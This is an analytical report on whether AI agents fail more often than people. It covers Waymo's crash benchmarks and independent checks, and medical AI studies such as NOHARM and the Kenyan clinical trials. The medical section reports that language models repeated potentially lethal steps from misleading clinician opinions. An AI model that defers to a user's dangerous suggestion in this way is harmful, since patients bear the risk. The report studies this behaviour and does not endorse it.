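Driving offers the best evidence so far on whether an AI agent fails more than people. Police have recorded human crashes for decades, and one company, Waymo, publishes both its crashes and its mileage. Waymo's researchers compared the company's crash rates with those of human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo now applies the same method on a public safety page, where the total had reached 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026.

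### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo's human crash rate is the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes divided by the miles people drove. The crash counts come from police reports that states collect, and the mileage comes from state and federal traffic estimates. The researchers include only passenger vehicles on surface streets (roads other than freeways) in the counties where Waymo operates. They classify each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars.

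These comparisons count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because counting crashes would understate how often each human driver crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, although each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi that collides with someone else's car after 100 miles has done no worse than either of them, but it would appear to crash twice as often if compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles. US police reports for 2022 cover about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, so the human rate is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

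Police reports also miss many crashes by human drivers. Waymo assumes that 32% of crashes with any injury go unreported, so it counts every 68 reported crashes as 100, which raises the human rate by about 47%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, because nobody has estimated how many airbag crashes go unreported. If some of these crashes do go unreported, those two comparisons understate the human crash rate.

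### Reweighting by where the robotaxis drive

Robotaxis spend much of their time in busy commercial districts, where people crash more often. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, all at Waymo, worked out how to adjust for this in *Dynamic Benchmarks* (2024). They divided each county into squares of about 1.27 square kilometres, calculated the human crash rate in each and averaged the rates according to where Waymo's cars had driven:

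human benchmark = sum over all areas of (share of robotaxi miles in the area × human crash rate in the area)

Suppose a city has only two areas.

| | Human crashes per million miles | Share of human miles | Share of robotaxi miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 6 | 20% | 70% |
| Suburbs | 2 | 80% | 30% |

The ordinary human average is (0.2 × 6) + (0.8 × 2) = 2.8 crashes per million miles. The reweighted benchmark is (0.7 × 6) + (0.3 × 2) = 4.8. A robotaxi fleet with 3 crashes per million miles would have a crash rate 7% above the ordinary average but 38% below the reweighted benchmark.

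The real adjustments were smaller but still substantial. With Waymo's mileage up to June 2024, reweighting raised the human benchmark by 10% to 47% in San Francisco and by 12% to 20% in the county around Phoenix, depending on the severity of the crashes. In Los Angeles, the change ranged from a 7% decrease to a 34% increase. The method depends on good mileage estimates for each square, but the road-by-road traffic data omit many local streets, which is partly why Chen and colleagues avoided smaller squares.

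Annual traffic estimates also don't show what time of day people drive, so Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues added mileage data by hour and day in *Do time of day and day of week matter*. Waymo's summary of the results, *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), reports that between midnight and 4 a.m. people crash 2 to 5 times as often as their overall average on weekdays and 2.5 to 6 times as often at weekends. Those hours account for 1.5% of human miles and about four times that share of Waymo's. Across 127 million miles, Waymo had 359 fewer injury crashes than people would have had at the same places and times, and 189 of the avoided crashes fell between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

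Driving at night is dangerous partly because streets are dark and partly because more drivers are drunk or tired. Comparing robotaxis with human drivers at the same hours therefore counts sobriety as part of the robotaxi's safety advantage, which is less appropriate when the robotaxi replaces a sober taxi driver. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used human Uber drivers in San Francisco as a comparison group and found that automated cars with a safety driver aboard crashed about as often as human drivers. Waymo notes that no public data cover both the crashes and the mileage of professional drivers across a wide range of crash severities.

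### Results through June 2026

The table shows how many crashes people would have had over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, according to the reweighted benchmark, and how many Waymo had. The totals in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals use the Poisson model and treat the human rate as known, so they leave out any error in the benchmark.

| | People (expected) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
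|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
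| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

Intersection crashes account for nearly half of the injury crashes avoided, and they also showed the largest reduction in the 56.7-million-mile study. Rear-end crashes fell least and now make up about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. Even a car that drives well has limited control over whether other vehicles hit it.

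Chance can't explain differences of this size, so the main uncertainty is in the benchmark. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Some results for single cities are much weaker evidence than they look. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about two over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had no such crashes about 15% of the time.

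### An independent check by the insurers' institute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, made its own comparison with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, its researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took data on Waymo's crashes from filings that the federal road safety regulator requires, and data on human crashes from state police records.

The two sources cover very different events. Throughout the study period, companies had to report any contact, however slight. One filing describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Waymo calculates that in 41% of its reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour. Human drivers generally have to report only crashes that injure someone or cause damage above a threshold ($1,000 in California and Texas,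 $300 in Arizona).

Many drivers don't report even those, sometimes because they fear higher insurance premiums. Teoh and colleagues cite a federal study by Blincoe and others (2023), which found that over half of all US crashes in 2019 went unreported, including about a third of those with injuries. Waymo takes its 32% figure from the same study. For crashes with only property damage, Waymo's page gives the study's figure as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another.

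Teoh and colleagues dealt with both problems by reading the filings. They merged 1,692 records into 977 incidents, then removed those that happened off public roads, were not crashes or occurred while a person was driving. For each of the 736 that remained, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They always counted an airbag deployment as reportable, but usually did not count a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on a case, and all three discussed any case without that agreement.

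The researchers judged 80 crashes reportable and another 79 possibly reportable, and counted both groups, which together made up 22% of all the crashes. Waymo cars were involved in 89 of these 159 crashes, and in 64 of those 89 they were driving without a human driver.

| Reportable crashes per million miles | Waymo | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
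| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95% interval for the overall reduction runs from 60% to 75%. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, and people drove 222 billion. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than that of human drivers, close to Waymo's own current figure of 82%. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often, although chance could explain the second difference.

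The result depends heavily on the reasonable-person rule. If the researchers had counted all 372 incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars, Waymo would have appeared to crash 83% more often than people. The rule is subjective, but ordinary errors of judgement could not have produced Waymo's 68% lower crash rate. To match the human rate, Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes instead of 64, so 139 of the 308 incidents the researchers rejected would have had to be reportable. The researchers also checked their judgements against the filings, which mentioned police involvement in 16% of the crashes they rejected, 42% of the uncertain ones and 68% of those they considered reportable.

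Teoh and colleagues did not reweight the human rate by where Waymo drove. Applying the formula to their four cities lowers that rate only from 4.06 to 3.84, because Waymo drove more than half its miles in Phoenix, where people crash most. Waymo's rate would then be 67% below the human rate instead of 68%. Differences between neighbourhoods could matter more, and these figures can't correct for them.

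### Why San Francisco and Austin look different

Austin's result comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. The true rate there could plausibly be anything from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. (The study gives the difference as 3%, while IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 4%, apparently because one figure comes from rounded rates.)

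San Francisco's smaller gap is harder to explain, and Teoh and colleagues offer no cause. Waymo's crash rate was only moderately higher there than in Phoenix, but the human rate was about half of Phoenix's. One likely reason is that the San Francisco data are missing some human crashes. Chen and colleagues note that some California police agencies send the state only some of their records of crashes without injuries, or none. Injury crashes made up 53% of the human total in San Francisco, compared with 29% in Phoenix. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate.

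The comparison also depends on the area covered. Waymo drove mainly within the city, while the institute's human figures cover a larger urban region that includes Oakland. Comparing the two human benchmarks for injury crashes shows the effect of this difference.

| Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's benchmark | Without its correction for unreported crashes | The institute's |
|---|---|---|---|
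| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction alone roughly accounts for the difference between the benchmarks, though the match is partly luck because Waymo also reweights and uses different years. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times the institute's after removing the correction. Dense city streets probably explain much of this gap, but its size is a good reason for outside researchers to check the San Francisco benchmark in detail. Waymo has an advantage there under either benchmark, but how large it is depends on which one is used.

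### Comparing crashes without knowing the mileage

Most operators publish too little mileage data to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, using federal filings from all operators and a national sample of police-reported human crashes. A language model sorted the written accounts into standard crash types.

Jang compared crashes of driverless cars from 2021 to 2024 with crashes of human drivers. The share that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars, depending on which crashes he counted. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large. Jang used a model to identify crash types, and it was correct only 74% of the time where he could check it. Its errors would make the single-vehicle difference look smaller than it is, but he could not check the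 turning crashes directly.

A robotaxi can have a smaller share of single-vehicle crashes than people do without having them less often. If people have 4 crashes per million miles and a robotaxi has 10, and one of each is a single-vehicle crash, the share is 25% for people and 10% for the robotaxi, even though the robotaxi crashes far more overall. Jang's results are more reassuring for Waymo than for other companies, because separate studies show that Waymo's total crash rate is low.

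Jang also used a method called quasi-induced exposure, which estimates exposure from the crashes themselves. In a rear-end collision, the vehicle in front is usually a bystander that happened to be in the way. If so, the number of times a type of vehicle gets hit from behind indicates how much it is on the road. Dividing the number of times it hits others by the number of times others hit it then shows how prone it is to cause such crashes:

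striking ratio = rear-end crashes as the striking vehicle ÷ rear-end crashes as the struck vehicle

The ratio of rear-end crashes in which a driver hits another vehicle to those in which the driver is hit is 1 for human drivers, since each crash between two of them counts once on each side. For driverless cars it was 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), so other vehicles rear-ended them about eight times for every time they rear-ended another vehicle. The institute's data are similar. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymo's cars hit the other vehicle twice and were hit 13 times.

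The method fails if driverless cars cause other drivers to rear-end them, for instance by braking abruptly. If such braking doubled the number of times others hit them, the corrected ratio would be about 0.24, still far below 1. The institute's mileage-based figures don't suggest that others hit Waymo's cars unusually often.

### Tow trucks and empty cars

Although towing normally suggests a severe crash, it is a misleading measure for robotaxis because operators send a truck for any car that can't resume driving itself, even if the only damage is to a sensor. In Jang's full collection, only the automated vehicle needed a tow in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle needed one in 159, even though the automated vehicle was usually standing still.

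Jang shows how much counting any tow as a sign of severity can distort a comparison. Under that measure, backing crashes made up about ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. When he counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes remained, and the driverless share of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way fell from 2.2 times the human share to about a third of it.

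Empty cars distort injury figures in the opposite direction, making driverless crashes look less severe. A human-driven car always contains someone who can get hurt, but nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars in the institute's study had nobody inside. In Jang's data, someone was injured in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human ones, a gap of about 37 percentage points. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raises the first figure to 44% and narrows the gap to 22 points, so empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. The adjustment is imperfect because cars carrying passengers may use different streets, at different hours, than cars returning to a depot.

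Driving without passengers also lowers injury rates per mile. If Waymo's cars had always carried passengers, and injuries had risen in the same proportion as in Jang's data, Waymo would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, and its reduction compared with human drivers would have been 72% instead of 82%. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars explain only a small part of its advantage. Exposing fewer people to crashes also benefits the public, although it isn't evidence of better driving.

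### Insurance claims

Liability insurance pays when a customer is responsible for someone else's injury or damage, so claims reflect fault better than crash counts do. Claims also don't depend on whether anyone called the police. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on two studies that compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. They adjusted the human rates for the postcodes where Waymo drove.

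The first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. The second covered about 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. To test whether Waymo does well simply because its cars are new, the second study also compared them with only human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so new safety equipment explains little of the difference.

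Insurance claims also have weaknesses. People may be more willing to claim against a large company than against a neighbour, which would make Waymo look worse. Insurers' records are also private, unlike the federal filings, which anyone can download, so outsiders can't easily check the results.

### The RAVE checklist

*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) gives 15 recommendations for studies that compare automated driving systems with human drivers. Researchers from Waymo, its then competitor Cruise, the IIHS, insurers and universities agreed on them. Researchers should first make sure that crashes and mileage are comparable between the automated system and human drivers. Where bias may remain, they should test how much it matters or choose the assumption that makes the automated system look worse. Teoh and colleagues chose such an assumption when they counted every "maybe"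 as a reportable crash. Researchers should also prefer outcomes they can measure directly, and they should report the uncertainty in their estimates.

Other recommendations are that researchers should identify their data, describe where and how the vehicles operated, explain each step well enough for others to repeat it, and acknowledge the study's limitations. They should also keep their conclusions within the scope of the study's question and be cautious about using minor crashes to predict severe ones.

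The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Suppose one system drives 1 million miles per crash, compared with 750,000 for people, and another drives 500,000, compared with 250,000 for people. Both go 250,000 miles further per crash than people, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

Following the list makes a study easier to check, but none of its 15 items calls for an outside audit of the data. Waymo says its own studies follow the list.

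### Weighing the objections

Waymo's employees designed its benchmark and wrote most of the studies, and the company profits from the results. It does publish its crash list and its mileage by area, so others can repeat the calculations. The institute's similar finding is the best answer to concerns about this conflict of interest, though it is not fully independent, because Teoh and colleagues also had to rely on Waymo's mileage. If Waymo's fleet were no safer than people, the company would have to have overstated its miles about threefold to produce the institute's 68%. Missing crash reports are a more realistic worry. According to the federal regulator, Cruise did not fully report a 2023 crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. Hiding enough injury crashes to change Waymo's overall result would be much harder, since injured people, police and insurers have records too.

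Waymo's cars can ask staff for help in confusing situations, so the crash rates describe the cars and staff together. Human crash records similarly include the effect of passengers who warn the driver. This is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the service, but it doesn't show how safe the software would be alone, or whether safety would suffer if each staff member had to help more cars. The federal filings don't distinguish advice from remote driving.

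The results apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. None of Waymo's main cities gets much snow, and the comparisons exclude freeways. Reweighting by place accounts for some differences between streets, but not for every difference in weather, traffic or speed. About 48% of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Without mileage for each type of road, nobody can tell how much of Waymo's advantage comes from choosing slower streets.

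Counting every crash regardless of fault probably makes Waymo look worse. Teoh and colleagues thought its car was the main contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly in 5 more. When two human drivers crash into each other, one of them is usually the main contributor, so a human driver would be the main contributor in around half of such crashes. But these judgements depend on accounts written by the companies. Jang used his language model on those accounts and identified only 7 of 26 crashes in which other data showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. Both crash counts and fault judgements can also miss indirect harm. If a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits another car, Waymo's comparison leaves the crash out because nothing touched the robotaxi. Police data likewise leave out human drivers whose cars were not touched.

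The comparison is with average drivers, not careful and competent ones. A lower crash rate per mile also doesn't guarantee fewer total crashes, because cheap robotaxis could add traffic. Waymo writes that overall driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel its benefit. The relevant figure is more favourable to Waymo, because with injury crashes 82% less frequent, its cars would have to drive about five and a half miles for every human mile they replaced.

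Fatal crashes are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers do. Waymo says it does not report them separately because it has not yet driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference. The institute's study recorded no fatal Waymo crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than people would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result. Once there is enough mileage, the comparison will depend heavily on which human drivers are used as the benchmark, because drivers in Memphis are in fatal crashes on surface streets 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston.

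None of this evidence shows that other companies' cars are safe. Cruise had 50 crashes that the institute considered reportable and Zoox had 10, but neither published enough mileage to calculate comparable rates. Jang's striking ratio for all operators except the largest was 0.143, with an interval from 0 to 0.45, which is encouraging but covers only rear-end crashes. Companies with poor records also have the least reason to publish their mileage, so the published results may make the industry look safer than it is. Teoh and colleagues recommend that the regulator require every operator to report its miles by month, place and type of supervision. They could then test other fleets as they tested Waymo's. The work would be much faster if the regulator also standardised the crash reports, which they had to read one by one.

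## Comparisons with clinicians in medicine

Police reports give researchers a rough count of human crashes, but no comparable record covers the harm that clinicians cause. Hospitals can count this harm in several ways, and the results can differ almost ninetyfold. Unlike self-driving cars, most of the AI systems compared with clinicians only give advice. They are therefore not AI agents in the strict sense, and most of the evidence concerns their recommendations rather than their actions.

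### How often hospital care causes serious harm

In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) applied three methods of counting adverse events to the same 795 patients. They chose the patients at random from adults admitted to three large US hospitals in October 2004. An adverse event was any unintended injury from medical care that required extra monitoring, treatment or time in hospital, or that killed the patient.

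The simplest method relies on staff to report such events voluntarily. Another, the Patient Safety Indicators, uses software to search the diagnosis codes that hospitals assign at discharge. In the Global Trigger Tool, a form of chart review, nurses and pharmacists search a patient's record for "triggers", such as an abnormal test result or a dose of an antidote, and investigate each one to see whether care injured the patient. A physician then checks their conclusions.

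| | Voluntary reports | Patient Safety Indicators | Global Trigger Tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse events found | 4 | 35 | 354 | 393 |
| Events in the three most severe categories | 2 | 5 | 26 | 33 |
| Severe events per 1,000 admissions | 2.5 | 6.3 | 33 | 42 |

(The columns add up exactly to the total, so the researchers seem to have credited each event to a single method. That rules out a capture-recapture estimate, because the overlap between methods is unknown.)

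At one of the hospitals, a physician-led team also reviewed each patient's full records, including those from other visits. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, calls this kind of detailed expert review the gold standard. Measured against it, the trigger tool identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered an adverse event, the Patient Safety Indicators 5.8% and voluntary reports none. Even expert reviewers can find only what somebody wrote down, and Classen and colleagues note that researchers who watch care directly find more adverse events.

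Staff in these hospitals had reported only 2 of the 33 most severe events, so comparing only severe failures would not have solved the problem. If evaluators used the trigger tool to check an AI system's patients but took the human figure from voluntary reports, the system would appear to cause almost 90 times as many adverse events as clinicians, even if both were equally safe.

The rate of harm also depends on how harm is defined. Classen and colleagues found at least one adverse event in 33.2% of admissions, while chart reviews of patients from 1984 and 1992 in New York, Utah and Colorado had found them in fewer than 4%. Classen and colleagues attribute part of the gap to their broader definition, which did not require an event to be preventable or to cause major disability. An unforeseeable reaction to the right drug counts as an adverse event, but the doctor who prescribed it did nothing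 wrong, and an AI system would have caused the same injury by recommending it. The figure of 42 severe events per 1,000 admissions therefore measures how dangerous hospital care was, and an unknown share of those events were due to clinicians' failures.

### Testing AI on real consultations

The NOHARM benchmark (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) avoids incomplete records by giving AI systems and physicians the same written cases. Its researchers began with real questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists about their patients. They chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered details to hide the patients' identities. They also made ten variants of each case, 1,000 in all, by adding or changing details that should not affect the advice.

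In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a serious reaction to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug, and her doctor asks whether she can have the next dose in two weeks. The answer the benchmark presents as stronger is to cancel the dose, involve her cancer specialist and refer her urgently to an allergist. A weaker answer is to give the infusion more slowly, after drugs to prevent another reaction.

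To grade such answers, the researchers compiled a list of good and bad things a doctor might do in each case. They asked eight language models for suggestions and condensed the results into 4,249 options. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists in the field, rated each option from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. Leaving out an option rated 7 or higher counts as an error of omission, and including one rated 3 or lower counts as an error of commission. An error's potential harm is severe for options rated 9 or 1, moderate for 8 or 2, and mild for 7 or 3.

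An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rate it severe. If they rate a test 9, 9 and 8, leaving it out is a moderate error. This rule prevents a single rater from making an error count as severe, but it also lowers the severe-error rate. If each rater independently recognised a severe error 80% of the time, all three would do so only 51% of the time (0.8³).

The share of cases with at least one potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% for the best AI system to 24.6% for the worst. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The 2.9% figure comes from *Independent benchmark* (2026), an announcement by AMBOSS, which sells the best-scoring system, although the benchmark's researchers are independent of the company. Systems that search medical references before answering, as AMBOSS's does, generally did better than general-purpose models.

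Small differences between systems mean little because the versions of each case are so alike. The researchers report that outcomes for versions of the same case had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. By the formula for effective sample size, 1,100 versions in groups of 11 contain about as much information as 116 to 183 independent cases. With so few, a true rate of about 1% to 7% could plausibly produce a result of 2.9%.

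### Compared with doing nothing

The researchers also graded a plan that reassures the patient and does nothing else. It could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases. The worst AI system tested had a rate about a third lower, and the best had a rate 92% lower.

This comparison also implies that about 37% of the cases included an action that all three raters considered critical, because a plan that does nothing omits every such action. If four-fifths of the worst system's severe errors were omissions, it left out a critical action in about 20% of all cases, which is more than half of the cases that had one. The 24.6% figure makes this weakness look smaller because its denominator includes cases with nothing critical to omit.

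Doing nothing is too easy a baseline for most of the patients in NOHARM, because they already had a doctor concerned enough to consult a specialist. The realistic alternatives were what that doctor would have done alone or the specialist's reply. The 37% figure also doesn't apply to patients in general, because the researchers chose clinically significant cases.

### What 101 physicians did with the same cases

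To measure how well generalists handle these cases, the researchers recruited 101 US physicians, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each physician wrote plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions, in varied order. In one condition, they could use the internet and medical references but no AI. In another, they could chat with GPT-5.4, the strongest model available for the study in April 2026. In the third, they could use anything, including commercial medical AI.

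Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. Some hardly used it, and those who did use it sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case. They often left out good advice from the model, and they still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. If they had added all the model's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians and the model as they had used it.

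These scores do not show who makes more severe errors. For AI systems, NOHARM gives the share of cases with a severe error, but its comparison of physicians with AI uses a composite called the severity-weighted F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision falls when a plan includes harmful actions, and recall is the share of appropriate actions that the plan includes. Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24, so leaving out one critical action lowers recall as much as leaving out three moderately important ones. If one physician omits a critical action in 10 of 100 similar cases, and another omits three moderately important actions in each of 10, they get the same recall, but the first has a severe-error rate of 10% and the second has a rate of zero.

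The composite can also hide the difference between errors of omission and commission. A cautious physician with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 score of 0.72, the same as a physician who scores 0.72 on both measures. The cautious physician leaves out more of what patients need but recommends less that could hurt them.

NOHARM is good evidence that leading models write more complete and appropriate plans for these cases than generalists do. Because severe errors weigh heavily in the score, it would be surprising if the models made many more of them than generalists. But the ratio of the models' severe error rate to the physicians' is still unknown. The researchers could estimate it from existing data, since physicians wrote 202 plans without access to AI and the same grading program checked them against the same lists. If 10% of those plans contained a severe error, the 95%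 interval would run from about 6% to 14%, or somewhat wider because each physician contributed two plans. That would be precise enough to distinguish physicians from both the best and the worst AI systems.

The plans that physicians wrote with AI are harder to interpret, because each side influences the other. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave models 61 published cases, first without and then with a clinician's opinion. When the opinion came from an expert, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, partly because they could copy it. When the opinion left out the correct diagnosis, they included it 5.4 points less often. Some of the misleading opinions also recommended steps that could have killed the patient. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these steps, and Gemini 3 Pro,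 at its high reasoning setting, repeated 11.1%. If a doctor suggests a dangerous step and the model endorses it, a grader who sees only the final plan can't tell whose error it was.

### Was the test fair to the physicians?

Each case began with a generalist who had asked for help, so the cases were hard for generalists by design. In ordinary practice these physicians would have asked for help too, but in the study they had to answer alone. Generalists are the right comparison group for clinics without access to specialists, but a hospital that wants AI to answer the questions its specialists now answer would need a comparison with specialists, and none took the test. The physicians were also volunteers recruited through social media and hospital mailing lists, so they may have included few of the small group of physicians who account for a large share of malpractice claims.

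The format probably favoured the AI systems. Models' recall improved with the length of their answers, and a model can write 500 words in seconds, while a busy physician may leave out advice that seems obvious. The grading program often counted an action as omitted if the plan implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The instructions asked for both, but the researchers suspect that physicians and models may not have treated them as part of the task. Using models to draw up the list of options may also have helped the AI systems, because the list is more likely to contain the kinds of actions models recommend. A harmful idea missing from the list would not lower anyone's precision, which could help either side.

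Doctors can also correct a plan after they write it. A doctor who forgets a blood test on Monday may order it when the patient calls on Thursday. Suppose 12% of physicians' plans and 6% of a model's plans omit something critical. If physicians correct two-thirds of their omissions in time, 4% of their patients remain at risk. If nobody follows up on the model's plans, 6% of its patients remain at risk, so the model is more dangerous. A test with one written answer can't measure how often physicians catch their own omissions. This limitation matters more for omissions than for commissions, because adding a missing test is easier than reversing the effects of a wrong drug.

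Finally, the raters judged what could happen to a patient, and nobody observed actual outcomes. The researchers warn that their rates are not the rates of harm in real care. Even a critical omission may do no damage if the patient turns out not to have the disease, or if a pharmacist or another doctor steps in. NOHARM's rates of 2.9% to 24.6% measure potential harm in difficult written cases from clinics, so they can't be compared with the hospital study's 42 severe events per 1,000 admissions, which were actual injuries, avoidable or not.

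### Extra time and an audience

Clinicians' performance also depends on the test conditions. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care electronic health records*, Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) asked seven British primary care doctors and GPT-4 to summarise 70 invented patient records. The doctors then rated the summaries without being told who had written them. On average, they rated the doctors' summaries 7.39 out of 10 and GPT-4's 7.00.

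The doctors took a median of 7 minutes and 8 seconds to read a record before they began to write, and in one case 20 minutes. GPT-4 needed a median of 16 seconds. A standard appointment in British general practice lasts 10 minutes, so a doctor who read for the median time would have less than three minutes left for the patient. The study therefore measured more careful reading than most patients get. With two minutes per record, the doctors would probably have missed more, and GPT-4 might have outperformed them instead of doing slightly worse.

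A preference for human work may also have raised the doctors' scores. All seven raters were co-authors of the study, and about 90% of the time they correctly identified whether a doctor or GPT-4 had written a summary. But in their comments on specific errors, they noted similar numbers of inaccuracies, 12 in the doctors' summaries and 11 in GPT-4's. They also judged GPT-4 less likely to omit important information, which is more relevant to patient safety.

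Being watched can also change performance. Besnier, Bonnet and Coudert (2026), in *Performance of artificial intelligence in the collection of patient history in general practice*, compared the notes of 204 French general practitioners with those of an AI tool that listened to the same consultations with 942 new patients. The doctors knew about the comparison, and the researchers suggest that this may have led them to take better histories than usual. If so, doctors' ordinary notes are less complete than the study shows. But the doctors also knew that the tool was taking notes, which may have made some of them write less. The study had no group of doctors who were unaware of the comparison, so we can't tell which effect was larger.

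The tool recorded 2,484 items of general medical history, compared with the doctors' 1,707. The doctors had left out many items on purpose, such as an old cough or a sprained ankle, so the difference overstates how much they missed. When they saw the tool's list, they kept only about 25% of its general history items but 90% of its drug allergies, which matter far more for safety because prescribing a drug to an allergic patient can kill. The tool recorded 83 allergy items and the doctors 68, a much smaller difference that chance could explain. A count of omissions is useful only if someone has decided beforehand which items a clinician needed to record.

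### What happened to patients

Two studies in Kenya followed patients rather than assessing only written answers. Both tested AI Consult, a tool built on an OpenAI model by Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. The tool checks the record during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must read a red warning before continuing, but makes every decision. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, so the human baseline differs from the American physicians in NOHARM.

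*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent physicians graded clinical records from the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The paper reports that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9. These figures imply that clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half.

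Yet in follow-up calls, only 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not have the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had it, a difference that could be due to chance. Most errors evidently did not prevent recovery. Counting every clinical error as a failure would give a human failure rate more than ten times as high as counting only the patients who said they were not feeling better.

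Korom and colleagues also report that Penda's patient safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. This is reassuring only if such reports capture most harm, and staff reports in the American hospitals captured almost none. The share of visits in which the tool's initial signal was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who used it, which suggests that they learned to avoid the errors it flagged. Once clinicians have worked with such a tool, their performance is no longer a baseline for care without AI, even when it is switched off.

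*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a later randomised trial, in which researchers assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, according to ReachMD, a medical education outlet. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* says the tool is safe and improved clinical decisions without significantly changing short-term outcomes.

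The trial was too small to support a strong claim about safety. If about half the patients were in each group, the ratio of the two failure rates is 1.1, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.84 to 1.45, so the tool could have reduced treatment failures by a sixth or increased them by nearly half. The true interval is wider because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. With about 94 patients per clinician and a correlation of only 0.01 between their results, the trial would contain as much information as about 5,000 independent patients.

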